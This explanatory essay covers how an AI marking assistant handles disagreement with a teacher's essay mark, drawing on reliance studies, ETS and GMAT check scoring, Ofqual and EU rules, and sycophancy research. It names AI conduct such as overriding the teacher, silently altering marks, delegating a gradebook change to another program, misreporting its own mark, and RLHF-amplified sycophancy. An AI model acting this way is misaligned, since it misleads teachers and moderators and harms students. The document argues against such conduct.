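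The tutors followed the AI less than the non-tutors did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. But without the AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the non-tutors, so the study can't show how people who are better at the task would behave.

The figures also show how indiscriminately the reasoning persuaded people. A verdict could only be "effective" or "not effective", so anyone who was wrong when the AI was right had disagreed with it, and so had anyone who was right when the AI was wrong. Without the AI's help, tutors' answers conflicted with 25.1% of its right verdicts and 48.4% of its wrong ones. Adding reasoning to the bare verdict won them over on another 5 percentage points of the right verdicts and 9 of the wrong ones:

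$$\frac{5.0}{25.1} = 20\% \qquad\qquad \frac{9.0}{48.4} = 19\%$$

The reasoning therefore removed about a fifth of the potential disagreements, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. For non-tutors, it removed about 9% in each case.

Reasoning of this kind does more good than harm only if the assistant is right in about half or more of its disagreements with the teacher. In the earlier example of a careful teacher and a confident assistant, the assistant was right in 37% of them. If the tutors' rates applied, written reasons would correct about 7 of every 100 disputed verdicts and turn about 12 from right to wrong. A language model can argue fluently for either 61 or 72, so the teacher can learn almost nothing from the fluency of an argument about which mark is right.

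*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result from an experiment on used-car prices, with 240 participants and an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not help people reject wrong advice.

Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments of the car's photographs and its specifications. When these agreed, seeing them made participants accept right advice more often (80%, up from 70.8%) and reject wrong advice less often (25%, down from 37.5%). But the AI was no more accurate when its assessments agreed. When they conflicted, seeing them made no difference. Three runs of one model that all give about 61 could mislead a teacher in the same way. Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining the conflict, which for this essay means explaining why the argument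 earned 13 instead of 20.

### Quoted passages and plausible ranges

The teacher can easily check a claim like "The only sentence about schools is the last line of page 5", because one other sentence about schools would refute it. "The argument lacks depth" is hard to check because it could apply to almost any essay. Tying the passage to a criterion also limits what is in dispute. The teacher can accept that the argument has a gap without reconsidering the mark for language, and can see how many marks depend on that gap.

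*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Michigan trial in which teaching assistants reviewed an AI system's feedback on essays. For each item in the mark scheme, the system highlighted relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the requirement and suggested a comment. Teaching assistants could reverse the judgement with a checkbox, and the designers deliberately left the score boxes empty. The teaching assistants said they could easily spot and correct the AI's mistakes. Students who received this feedback wrote revisions that were half a standard deviation better than those of students whose feedback came from teaching assistants alone. But the trial did not vary the screen, so we don't know how much the highlighting or the empty boxes contributed.

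A quotation can still mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answers with cited sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who were wrong when the AI was right switched 76.9% of the time if a source seemed to support the AI, and 34% if none did. Physicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

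The researchers did not randomly assign the support, and those last groups are small. But selective quotation is an obvious danger in marking too, since a weak sentence from a strong essay proves little. The teacher can check quotations against the whole essay, and the assistant can help by also quoting the best evidence for the teacher's mark. *From Evidence to Decision* discusses a similar approach called "evaluative AI", in which a system presents evidence for and against the options instead of recommending one.

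The assistant can also give a range instead of a single mark. Singh and colleagues cite work by Straitouri and colleagues in which showing experts a set of plausible answers narrowed their choices and improved the joint performance of expert and machine. But a range may not prevent anchoring. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) analyses an algorithm that shortlists options for a person to choose from. If the person takes the algorithm's ranking as the truth, the pair is always less accurate than the algorithm alone, however long the shortlist, because the person adds no knowledge but can still make mistakes. This case is extreme, but it shows why the teacher should mark the essay before seeing the range.

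The range must also reflect the machine's actual error. Without the teacher's mark, the compressed machine's best estimate for this essay is 63.6, with a typical error of 7 marks. An 80% range extends 1.28 times that error on either side, from 55 to 72, and the teacher's mark is just inside it. For an uncompressed machine with a typical error of 3 marks, the range would be 58 to 65. The teacher's mark would fall outside that range, which would be a reason to reconsider the total.

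### Wording the flag

Suppose the essay question was "How does sleep loss affect memory, and what should schools do about it?" After the teacher has entered 72, the compressed machine could show this flag:

> For argument, you gave 20 out of 25 and the assistant gave 13. The second half of the question asks what schools should do, and the assistant found one line on this, at the end of page 5: "Schools should take this evidence seriously." Page 2 applies the research to exam revision, which may also count. Your total of 72 is at the top of the assistant's plausible range for the whole essay, which is 55 to 72. The assistant tends to mark strong work low, and usually gives about 63 when teachers give 72. It would mark the argument again if it has missed a fuller answer, or if you told the class to answer only the first half.

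The first paragraph gives the teacher about a minute's work. In the second, the assistant tells the teacher not to lower the mark just because its own is lower, and the system could hide that paragraph until the teacher has reread the two passages. In the third, the assistant asks for information that the teacher may have and it may lack. The apparent gap in the answer, not the 11-mark difference, is this assistant's only reason for raising a flag.

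A vague flag would leave most of the work to the teacher:

> This mark may need review. The assistant's assessment differs significantly from yours.

To find out what is wrong, the teacher would have to reread the whole essay, which might take ten minutes. Some would ignore the flag and others would knock off a few marks to be safe. An overconfident flag is more likely to change the mark, but for bad reasons:

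> This essay merits 61, not a First. The argument lacks depth and critical engagement. Confidence: 95%.

It presents an estimate as a fact, makes a criticism that the teacher can't check, and adds a confidence figure, although researchers have found that such figures reveal little about errors in essay marks. It also doesn't mention that the assistant tends to mark strong work low.

### Flags that would lower a mark

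A rule that applies the same threshold to harsh and generous marks can still push high marks down and low marks up. Suppose the compressed machine flags every gap of ten marks or more. It would flag about 42% of the essays the teacher marks at 72 as too generous and about 22% of those marked at 52 as too harsh, with almost no flags in the opposite direction at either mark. Teachers who followed these flags would compress their own marks. The assistant can avoid this by allowing for compression and flagging unexpected gaps instead of large ones.

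Flagging only harsh marks would not be fair either. Average marks would drift upwards, and nobody would check generous marks for weak work. But a university may reasonably require stronger evidence before the assistant suggests a lower mark, since wrongly taking away a First can affect a student's degree or job prospects. Teachers may also struggle to resist such suggestions, since teachers in the Greek experiment corrected harsh marks less when the marks had an AI label.

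The university can adjust the earlier rule, to flag when the chance of a serious error is above 21%, to account for this. If it considers wrongly lowering a sound mark three times as harmful as before, the threshold for downward flags becomes 28/90, or 31%. If teachers also accept mistaken downward flags 10% of the time instead of 5%, it becomes 46/108, or 43%. Upward flags could keep the 21% threshold, but the university should then expect more marks to rise than fall.

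An assistant that compresses marks towards the middle needs extra evidence before it suggests lowering a strong essay's mark or raising a weak one's. Concern for the student supports extra caution only about lowering the strong essay's mark. For an essay marked 72, both considerations favour never suggesting a lower mark without a passage or fact that the teacher can check.

Even balanced flags can have uneven effects if people accept them selectively. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges were less willing to accept harsh recommendations for young defendants and lenient ones for older defendants. Teachers might likewise accept a lower mark for one student but reject it for another whose essay has the same gap. Leaving names off the flag makes this harder, though a teacher may still recognise the work.

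## Who settles the mark

After a flag, the essay still has two marks, 72 and 61, but the student's record needs one. An institution can let the teacher decide, bring in a second human reader, average the two marks or let the machine's mark stand. It should choose its rule before marking begins, because someone who has seen both marks could choose the rule that gives the result they prefer.

The table compares these rules under the earlier assumptions, and assumes that a second human reader is as accurate as the teacher. The accurate machine is the uncompressed one with a typical error of 3 marks. The last two columns give the chance that an essay deserving 75 gets a final mark below 70 and so loses its First.

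| Rule | Typical error, compressed machine | Typical error, accurate machine | First lost, compressed machine | First lost, accurate machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's mark stands | 5.0 | 5.0 | 16% | 16% |
| Second human reads if the gap is 10 or more, and the human marks are averaged | 4.3 | 4.4 | 16% | 14% |
| Second human reads every essay, and the human marks are averaged | 3.5 | 3.5 | 8% | 8% |
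| Teacher's and machine's marks averaged | 4.6 | 2.9 | 50% | 4% |
| Machine's mark stands | 7.7 | 3.0 | 84% | 5% |

Averaging the teacher's mark with the compressed machine's reduces the typical error from 5.0 to 4.6, but half the students whose essays deserve 75 would lose their First. An institution that looked only at the typical error might miss this, because the gains all come from the middle of the scale, where most essays are. With the accurate machine, the same rule beats every other rule in the table, including a second human reading of every essay.

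Calling in a second human only when the machine's and teacher's marks differ widely requires far fewer readings than double marking. It adds a reading for 27% of essays with the compressed machine and 9% with the accurate one. But with the compressed machine it doesn't help strong essays that the teacher has marked too low, because the machine usually marks them low as well, so the gap is too small to prompt a second reading.

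### Check scores on the GRE

ETS used the large-gap rule for essays in the GRE, its test for applicants to graduate school. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE*, describe the procedure as it then worked:

1. One human rater scores the essay, and so does e-rater.
2. If the two scores are close, the human score stands.
3. If they are not, a second human reads the essay, and ETS averages the two human scores.
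4. If the two humans differ by more than a point, another human scores the essay.

E-rater's score can therefore lead to another reading, but it never counts towards the student's result. If a university followed the same steps with a limit of ten marks, the gap between 72 and 61 would send the essay to a second human reader. If that reader gave 68, the final mark would be 70 and the student would keep the First. If that reader gave 55, the two human marks would be far apart, and a third person would have to read the essay.

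The design also limits the harm when the machine favours some students. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports that e-rater's GRE scores differed notably from human scores for certain demographic groups, but that check scoring had prevented these differences from harming examinees' scores. Ramineni and Williamson suspected that the differences arose because human raters seemed to apply conditional rules, while e-rater added up weighted features. For instance, a rater might refuse a high score to any essay without a clear position, whereas a weighted sum lets good vocabulary make up for the lack of one.

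The machine's bias can still affect final marks, because its marks determine which essays get a second reading. Suppose the accurate machine marks one group's essays 5 marks too high. That group gains 5 marks if the machine's mark stands and 2.5 if it is simply averaged with the teacher's. Under check scoring the group gains about 0.6 of a mark, because the machine's high marks mostly trigger second readings of essays that the teacher marked harshly. The share of the group's essays that need a second reader also rises, from 9% to 20%.

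ETS saw a similar increase in workload when it tested a version of e-rater that was deliberately biased to imitate an engine trained on less able test-takers (Breyer, Attali and colleagues, 2014, *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*). Adjudications rose by 5% to 8%, but the final scores agreed more closely with all-human scoring than before, probably because more essays received a second human score. Check scoring therefore turns a machine's bias mainly into extra work for people, which is a good trade as long as the institution can pay for it.

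### Letting the machine contribute

When the teacher and a good machine give similar marks, check scoring wastes the machine's information and leaves all of the teacher's error in the result. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, proposed combining the human and machine scores instead, and compared six ways of doing so on six samples of essays. ETS's later guidance for GRE test-takers describes a rule of this kind, which averages the human and e-rater scores when they closely agree and uses two human scores when they don't.

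The GMAT, a test for business school applicants, had a contributory rule years earlier. Siegert and Guo (2009), in *Assessing the Reliability of GMAT Analytical Writing Assessment*, explain that each of its two essays received two ratings from 0 to 6, one of which could come from a machine. If the ratings differed by more than a point, a human gave a third. Otherwise their average counted, so the machine could move an essay's score at most half a point from the human's rating. Of 148,210 tests from 2006 and early 2007, 125,291 had a machine rating for both essays and needed no adjudication, so at most about 15% needed a third rater. The GMAT dropped its essay section in the shorter version introduced in November 2023.

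In the GMAT samples, the machine's scores were spread slightly more widely than the humans', with an average standard deviation of 0.98 against 0.94. Siegert and Guo had left out the essays with the largest disagreements, but an engine that severely compressed its scores is very unlikely to have produced these figures. Averaging was therefore much safer on the GMAT than it would be with the models that marked the psychology essays. Before a university lets its assistant contribute to the mark, it needs this kind of evidence about that assistant and a fixed limit on how far the assistant can change the mark.

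### Why the assistant should defer

None of these rules lets the assistant decide for itself that its mark of 61 should stand. Deferring to the teacher is easy to justify when the teacher marks more accurately, but some models are already more accurate on some tasks, and deference then needs a different justification.

One reason is that someone must answer for the mark. A student who asks why an essay got 61 needs a person who can explain the decision, admit a mistake and change the mark. Williamson lists accountability and the ability to contest a decision among the UK's principles for regulating AI, but notes that regulators haven't yet settled how much human involvement is enough. An assistant can produce reasons when a student appeals, but those may not be why it gave the mark, and it faces no consequences for being wrong.

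Students also seem to care who marks their work. *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) cites studies in which South African and South Korean students often distrusted AI as a grader. Copeland also argues that students come to university partly for their instructors' expertise, and lose some of it when an AI drafts the feedback with little help from the instructor.

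The teacher also knows things the assistant doesn't, such as an instruction given in a lecture. The assistant can ask about these, but it can't know in advance which questions to ask. If it overrode the teacher, it might never learn the missing fact.

If a hundred teachers each misjudge some essays, they mark some too high and others too low, and their errors affect different students. A single assistant that could overrule all of them would repeat its own error in every class. Even an assistant with a typical error of 3 marks might be the wrong choice to decide the final mark if it marks every student who writes in plain sentences 3 marks too low.

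These are reasons for the assistant not to take authority it lacks. An institution could still give the machine's mark some weight, since the people who adopt that rule can answer for it, test it and repeal it.

### Why silence is worse

An assistant that deferred by saying nothing would spare the teacher an awkward moment but harm the student. The student takes no part in the exchange between teacher and assistant and usually never learns that they disagreed. If the teacher missed two pages of an essay and gave it 58 when it deserved 68, the student would see only a disappointing mark.

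Students at UK universities may have little chance to correct a misjudged mark once it is final. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) explains that universities can reject an appeal that merely disputes academic judgement. The Higher Education Act 2004 also bars the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles students' complaints in England and Wales, from considering such disputes. The best chance to catch an error of judgement is therefore before the mark becomes final, when the assistant may be the only reader besides the teacher.

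Silence also misleads the teacher and the institution, who may assume that an unflagged mark is sound. The institution can prevent some of this by publishing the threshold for flags, so that everyone knows that no flag doesn't mean agreement. But if a disagreement meets the threshold and the assistant stays silent to please the teacher, the institution loses the check that the assistant was meant to provide.

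### One objection, then compliance

The assistant can state its disagreement once, with its evidence, then carry out the teacher's decision and leave a truthful record, rather than overruling the teacher or saying nothing. For the sleep essay, it flags a concern about how the essay handles the half of the question on schools. The teacher rereads the passages, decides that the discussion of exam revision on page 2 is enough, and keeps the 72. The assistant enters 72 and records both marks, the passages and the teacher's reason.

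The assistant should object to a teacher's mark only once, because repeating the objection adds no evidence. A teacher with sixty essays left might give way on the third reminder just to stop the reminders. If the assistant later finds new evidence, such as a page missing from the scan the teacher opened, it should tell the teacher, even though it has already questioned the mark.

What the teacher asks for next may test the arrangement harder:

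| The teacher asks the assistant to | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Enter the 72 | Enter it |
| Draft feedback that explains the 72 | Draft it from the teacher's reasons and passages in the essay |
| Argue the best case for a First | Make the case, labelled as an argument for one side |
| Write that the essay discusses school policy in depth | Point out the single sentence on page 5 and offer accurate wording |
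| Record that the assistant also gave 72 | Refuse, and keep the 61 in the record |

The assistant can help with a mark it doubts because reasonable markers can differ and the teacher has the authority to choose. It should not make a false statement about the essay or its own mark, because the teacher's authority cannot make the statement true. If it recorded the teacher's 72 as its own mark, it would also deceive the moderator, who would think two independent readings had produced a First.

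An assistant that enters a mark it believes is wrong is more open to a charge of complicity when the error is certain. In an ordinary disagreement the charge is weak, because the assistant may well be the one that is wrong. But suppose the criterion marks add up to 62, the recorded total is 72, and the teacher dismisses the flag without giving a reason. That total is wrong however anyone judges the essay. The institution should have its system hold such a mark until a person resolves the difference, so that the assistant doesn't have to choose between entering the wrong total and overriding the teacher.

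The record could also be used to monitor teachers. Teachers who expect a manager to count their disagreements with the machine have a reason to match its marks, and a second mark is much less useful if it isn't independent. The institution should therefore tell teachers who can read the record and why, and it shouldn't treat a single gap between marks as evidence of poor marking. It also has to make sure someone reads the record, because an unread objection doesn't help the student.

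### What the assistant should leave alone

The assistant shouldn't change a mark without authority, even to correct an obvious slip. If it silently changes the total from 72 to 62 because the criterion marks add up to 62, it may correct the wrong number. The teacher might have intended 20 for argument and typed 10. Asking the teacher would show which number is wrong and ensure that the teacher knows about any change.

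The assistant also shouldn't get the mark changed indirectly, such as by asking another program with access to the gradebook to do it. Writing feedback that quietly undermines the teacher's mark would be just as improper. A student who received a 72 would be confused by comments written for a 61. Comments written for a 68 would push a student who received a 58 towards an appeal that nobody had decided to encourage.

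The assistant should not tell the student that the teacher is wrong. The student would hear one side of an unresolved disagreement, from a system that may have pulled the mark towards the middle of the scale or missed an instruction. If the student asks whether the assistant gave a different mark, it can decline to discuss the marking process and explain how to ask the teacher for reasons or request a review. But it can't truthfully say there was no other mark. If the institution wants students to see both marks, it can release them with an explanation of how the assistant usually marks.

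The assistant shouldn't misreport its mark in either direction. If its mark is 61, reporting 66 to be tactful would hide the size of the disagreement from the moderator, and reporting 55 to get the teacher's attention would be equally false.

### Repeated and apparently discriminatory errors

A pattern across many essays can justify a stronger response than a disagreement over one mark. If a teacher keeps missing the last page of scanned scripts, the assistant should tell the teacher and suggest checking the scripts already marked. A pattern that appears to harm one group of students is more serious and harder to interpret.

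Suppose the assistant finds that a teacher gives one group of students higher marks than the machine's marks would predict. This would be very weak evidence of favouritism, because the machine's marks are compressed. If that group's essays really were 4 marks better on average, the machine would rate them only 1.4 marks higher, and would therefore predict that the teacher's marks would be about 1 mark higher. The other 3 marks would look like favouritism, although the teacher had marked fairly. The machine may also be biased for or against the group, as several models in earlier studies were.

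A numerical pattern like this is a good reason for people to re-mark a sample of the essays without names, but not to accuse anyone. Teachers deserve the same protection that Ofqual recommends for students suspected of cheating. According to Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*, Ofqual told exam boards to treat technological tools as sources of evidence rather than let them decide a case alone, because these tools produce both false positives and false negatives.

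Some evidence is much more direct. A teacher might write in a private note that students with a certain accent never deserve a First, or tell the assistant to take five marks off their essays. The assistant should refuse to deduct the marks. If the institution has authorised it to report such cases to a named moderator or equality officer, it should do so, quoting the teacher's words and leaving the conclusion to that moderator or officer.

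The institution has to set up that channel in advance, with rules about what to report, who reads the report and when the teacher learns of it. Telling the teacher first is usually fair, but it may be unwise where someone could delete the evidence. If no channel exists, the assistant should raise the problem with the teacher, decline to take part in the discrimination and leave an accurate record. It shouldn't choose someone else to tell, such as the student, a newspaper or the vice-chancellor, because it can easily misread a situation and nobody has agreed how to handle its accusations.

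### What AI developers ask of their models

The principles developers publish for their models' behaviour largely support objecting once and then complying. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

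In a marking system, the university or its supplier would normally be the developer in this sense, and the teacher would be the user. The university could therefore require the assistant to log every disagreement, and a teacher couldn't switch the log off. The assistant should also consider the student, who gives it no instructions, because the Spec includes care for the people a model's work affects. By default, the model should also approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective. A teacher can ask for the best case for a First, but the assistant shouldn't make that case merely because the teacher seems attached to the 72.

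In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old. On his reading, OpenAI wants a model to warn people when they are making a mistake but not to replace their judgement with its own. Under the Spec, the model should also make its actions legible, flag disagreements and not get round a prohibition by delegating the task. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, which are common in marking. An assistant can learn from the Spec not to lie about the 61, but not whether a thin paragraph on school policy is worth interrupting a teacher for.

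In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explains this order of authority by arguing that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. The same concern applies to marking on a smaller scale. If every assistant from one company overruled teachers whenever it thought an essay deserved a lower mark, the company would in effect be setting academic standards for thousands of courses.

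Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts more weight on character and judgement than on rules, a contrast that Mowshowitz also draws. Its advice for this situation is still close to OpenAI's. Anthropic wants Claude to act like a conscientious professional who says when a course of action seems mistaken but respects the final decision of the person in charge. Claude can decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should express disagreement through legitimate channels and avoid deception or sabotage.

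These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and in its own tests the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s per cent for compliance with an earlier version. An institution can't assume that its assistant will object, comply and report truthfully just because the developer has asked it to in a published document.

### Ofqual's rules

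Exam boards in England have less freedom than universities to choose a rule, because Ofqual has banned AI as the sole marker since September 2023. In an April policy paper, Ofqual (2024) described the ban as a precaution against unfairness in a high-stakes process, and saw opportunities for AI to complement human marking and check its quality. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* traces the rule to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". The rule therefore also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves, and the wording suggests that an AI couldn't conduct a review of marking alone.

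Williamson is slightly stricter in one passage of the January 2026 working paper, where she writes that using AI as a "sole or primary marker" would break the rules. An assistant that proposes a mark for a teacher to approve may still be the primary marker. One that checks marks after an examiner has finished is much less likely to break the rules, and Williamson notes that Ofqual particularly supports work on using AI for quality assurance. She concludes that current evidence doesn't justify a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, so each exam board would need evidence for its own subjects, question types and candidates.

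Ofqual's policy update of 16 July 2026 puts more emphasis on enabling safe innovation. *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from the British Association of Teachers of Deaf Children and Young People (BATOD), relays Ofqual's assurance that its regulatory approach "remains the same". *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, an industry body, welcomes the new emphasis and describes a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time. The system referred responses to people when its confidence was low and kept a full audit trail. If no person marked the remaining responses, that arrangement would break Ofqual's rule, however accurate the marks were.

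### European law and automated decisions

The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override their output. These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education.

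Under the Act, a system may also be exempt from the high-risk category if it looks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The Act's preamble gives the example of a tool that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles individual people. An assistant that proposes marks wouldn't qualify, so European law, like Ofqual, treats checking a teacher's marking more leniently than marking for the teacher.

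The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A degree result could well have such effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when another organisation draws strongly on it. A student could make the same argument about a machine mark that teachers almost always accept.

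The UK relaxed its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but the test is still whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. If nobody was, the people affected can ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. A teacher who marks the essay before seeing the machine's mark passes this test much more clearly than one who clicks "accept".

Students may also be able to read the assistant's record. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script are the candidate's personal data. The assistant's notes on an essay probably are too, so it should write notes that the teacher could defend to the student.

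### Academic judgement

British universities have another reason to care who decided the mark. Students can't dispute academic judgement, which the Independent Adjudicator defines as a judgement on a matter where "the opinion of an academic expert is essential". Wonkhe argues that universities could lose this protection by relying on AI, because it depends on an expert having read the work and formed a view. Whether an expert did so is a question of fact, which the Adjudicator can investigate.

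In a related complaint, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the university denied it. In its case summary of July 2025, the Adjudicator found it reasonable for the university to give more weight to the marker's account of how they had marked the work than to an AI-detection tool. Universities will find that defence harder to make once an assistant is officially part of the marking, because the marker's account will then include the assistant.

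Wonkhe also points out that a system that proposes a mark for a human to approve saves time only if the academic doesn't fully redo the thinking, and in that case the mark may not be the academic's judgement. No court or adjudicator has yet settled when an approved mark counts as the academic's own. An assistant that works after the teacher has marked avoids this problem but adds to the teacher's work.

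The record would be the main evidence in such a dispute. If it shows that the teacher gave 72 before seeing the assistant's 61, then read the disputed passages and explained why the mark should stand, the university has strong evidence of academic judgement. The student has strong evidence that the teacher exercised no such judgement if the record shows that they opened the essay for eight seconds and accepted the 61.

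## Training an assistant to disagree well

To disagree well, the assistant must mark accurately, keep its mark when the teacher merely insists, change it when the teacher gives a good reason, and stay quiet when the disagreement isn't worth the teacher's time. Instructions alone don't reliably produce this combination. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, an instruction that helped a model resist false notes also made it ignore true ones. A developer can train the model instead, but the training signals that are easiest to collect reinforce the wrong behaviour.

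If a developer trains a model to predict a teacher's past marks with the smallest squared error, its best prediction for an essay is the average mark the teacher gives to similar essays. Averaging cancels the teacher's random errors but preserves their habits. If the teacher is 3 marks too generous and takes 2 marks off for plain sentences, the model will learn to do both. It will then agree closely with the teacher, and the agreement will look like independent support for the teacher's marks.

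The developer could instead reward the assistant whenever the teacher accepts its reply. An assistant that has given an essay 61 can earn this reward by moving to the teacher's 72 or by arguing more persuasively for the 61, and neither requires a better reading of the essay. Chen and colleagues found that written reasoning persuaded tutors about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, so the assistant could earn the reward almost as often by defending a bad mark as by defending a good one.

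Rewarding the assistant whenever the teacher changes a mark would encourage it to speak up, but also to interfere with sound marks. In the earlier example, flagging every gap of ten marks or more led the teacher to correct about 16 serious errors per thousand essays and to spoil about 12 sound marks. The assistant would be rewarded for all 28 changes.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Developers often train language models on people's preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and further training makes high-reward replies more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of a reply $y$ from $\pi_0(y)$ to

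$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose an assistant gives way to a mistaken teacher 30% of the time, and giving way always earns one more unit of reward than standing firm. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of giving way by about 2.7, and the rate rises to 54%. With $\beta = 2$ it rises to 76%. An assistant that gave way only 1% of the time would reach just 2.7% with $\beta = 1$, so a model that is already sure of its judgement is much safer.

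Shapira and colleagues measured how often agreeing with a mistaken user earns a higher reward than correcting them, using questions in which the user stated or defended a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

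Human preferences seem to be a weaker cause than this might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. An automated grader rated how far each reply endorsed the user's claim and judged whether the claim deserved endorsement.

| Collection | Preferred reply agrees more | Equally | Less | Gap (points) |
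|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and the gap was often largest where the user was right. For invalid claims about morals and relationships, however, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these preferences, so they can't rule out that a small gap does harm once training amplifies it. A model trained on cases where users were right could also learn to agree with users in general.

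In one experiment, researchers trained a model to score well with an automated judge. Another model wrote the judge's grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness, and the criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the criteria emphasised these values and 36.9% when they emphasised the opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, a university that grades its assistant's replies for "respecting the teacher's professional judgement" could also end up rewarding the assistant for leaving a teacher's errors uncorrected.

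Some sycophancy appears only when a model is in use. Placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. A system that remembers a teacher's experience and opinions should therefore keep them out of the marking prompt.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a teacher who rates an assistant's response to their own mark is in that position, so it would be safer to have other people rate the replies. The researchers also derive a remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of one unit would keep the rate at 30%. They have not trained a model with this penalty, and it works only if the developer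 knows when the user is wrong.

### A data set that contains the deserved mark

A marking data set can supply that knowledge if several experts mark each essay independently, without seeing the teacher's mark. Suppose four experts give an essay 64, 66, 69 and 65, for a reference mark of 66. The data set would include the essay with a teacher's mark of 66, with one that is too high, with one that is too low, and with none. The assistant should give the same mark of its own in all four versions. The teacher would then reply to the assistant's mark in one of several ways:

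| Teacher's reply | What the assistant should learn to do |
|---|---|
| Repeats that the essay is a First | Keep its mark |
| Points to a line in the mark scheme that the assistant misread | Mark that criterion again |
| Cites a passage that doesn't support the point | Check the passage and keep its mark |
| Says the class had to answer only the first half | Give a mark that depends on this, and attribute the statement to the teacher |

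In the training data, the quality of a teacher's reason must not reveal whether the teacher's mark is right. If teachers give reasons only when they are right, the assistant can learn to defer whenever a teacher gives a reason. Some examples should therefore pair a good reason with a wrong mark, such as an objection that justifies raising a mark from 61 to 66 but not to the teacher's 72.

No published study appears to have trained a marking assistant on data like this, so the data set is a proposal. In the closest test, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), four small open models were trained using factual and reasoning questions to keep right answers when a user pushed back, to correct wrong answers when given evidence, or to do both. With Llama 3.1 8B on fact-checking questions, training on pushback alone cut unjustified changes by 33 percentage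 points but also cut justified corrections by about 50 points. Training on both cut unjustified changes by 26 points and slightly increased justified corrections. But in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, joint training did not improve both behaviours.

One explanation is that giving in to a user and learning from one are partly the same behaviour. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that the two tendencies rose and fell together across models and remedies, with a correlation of 0.90 for open-weight models. A developer who measured only how often the assistant resisted the teacher could easily credit it with good judgement when it was just ignoring valid corrections.

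### An objective in three parts

The training objective proposed here would reward an honest forecast of the mark, penalise movement under mere insistence, and reward useful flags:

$$\text{loss} = \text{forecast penalty} + \lambda \times \text{movement on insistence} - \mu \times \text{flag reward}$$

The developer chooses the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$, and training makes the loss as small as possible.

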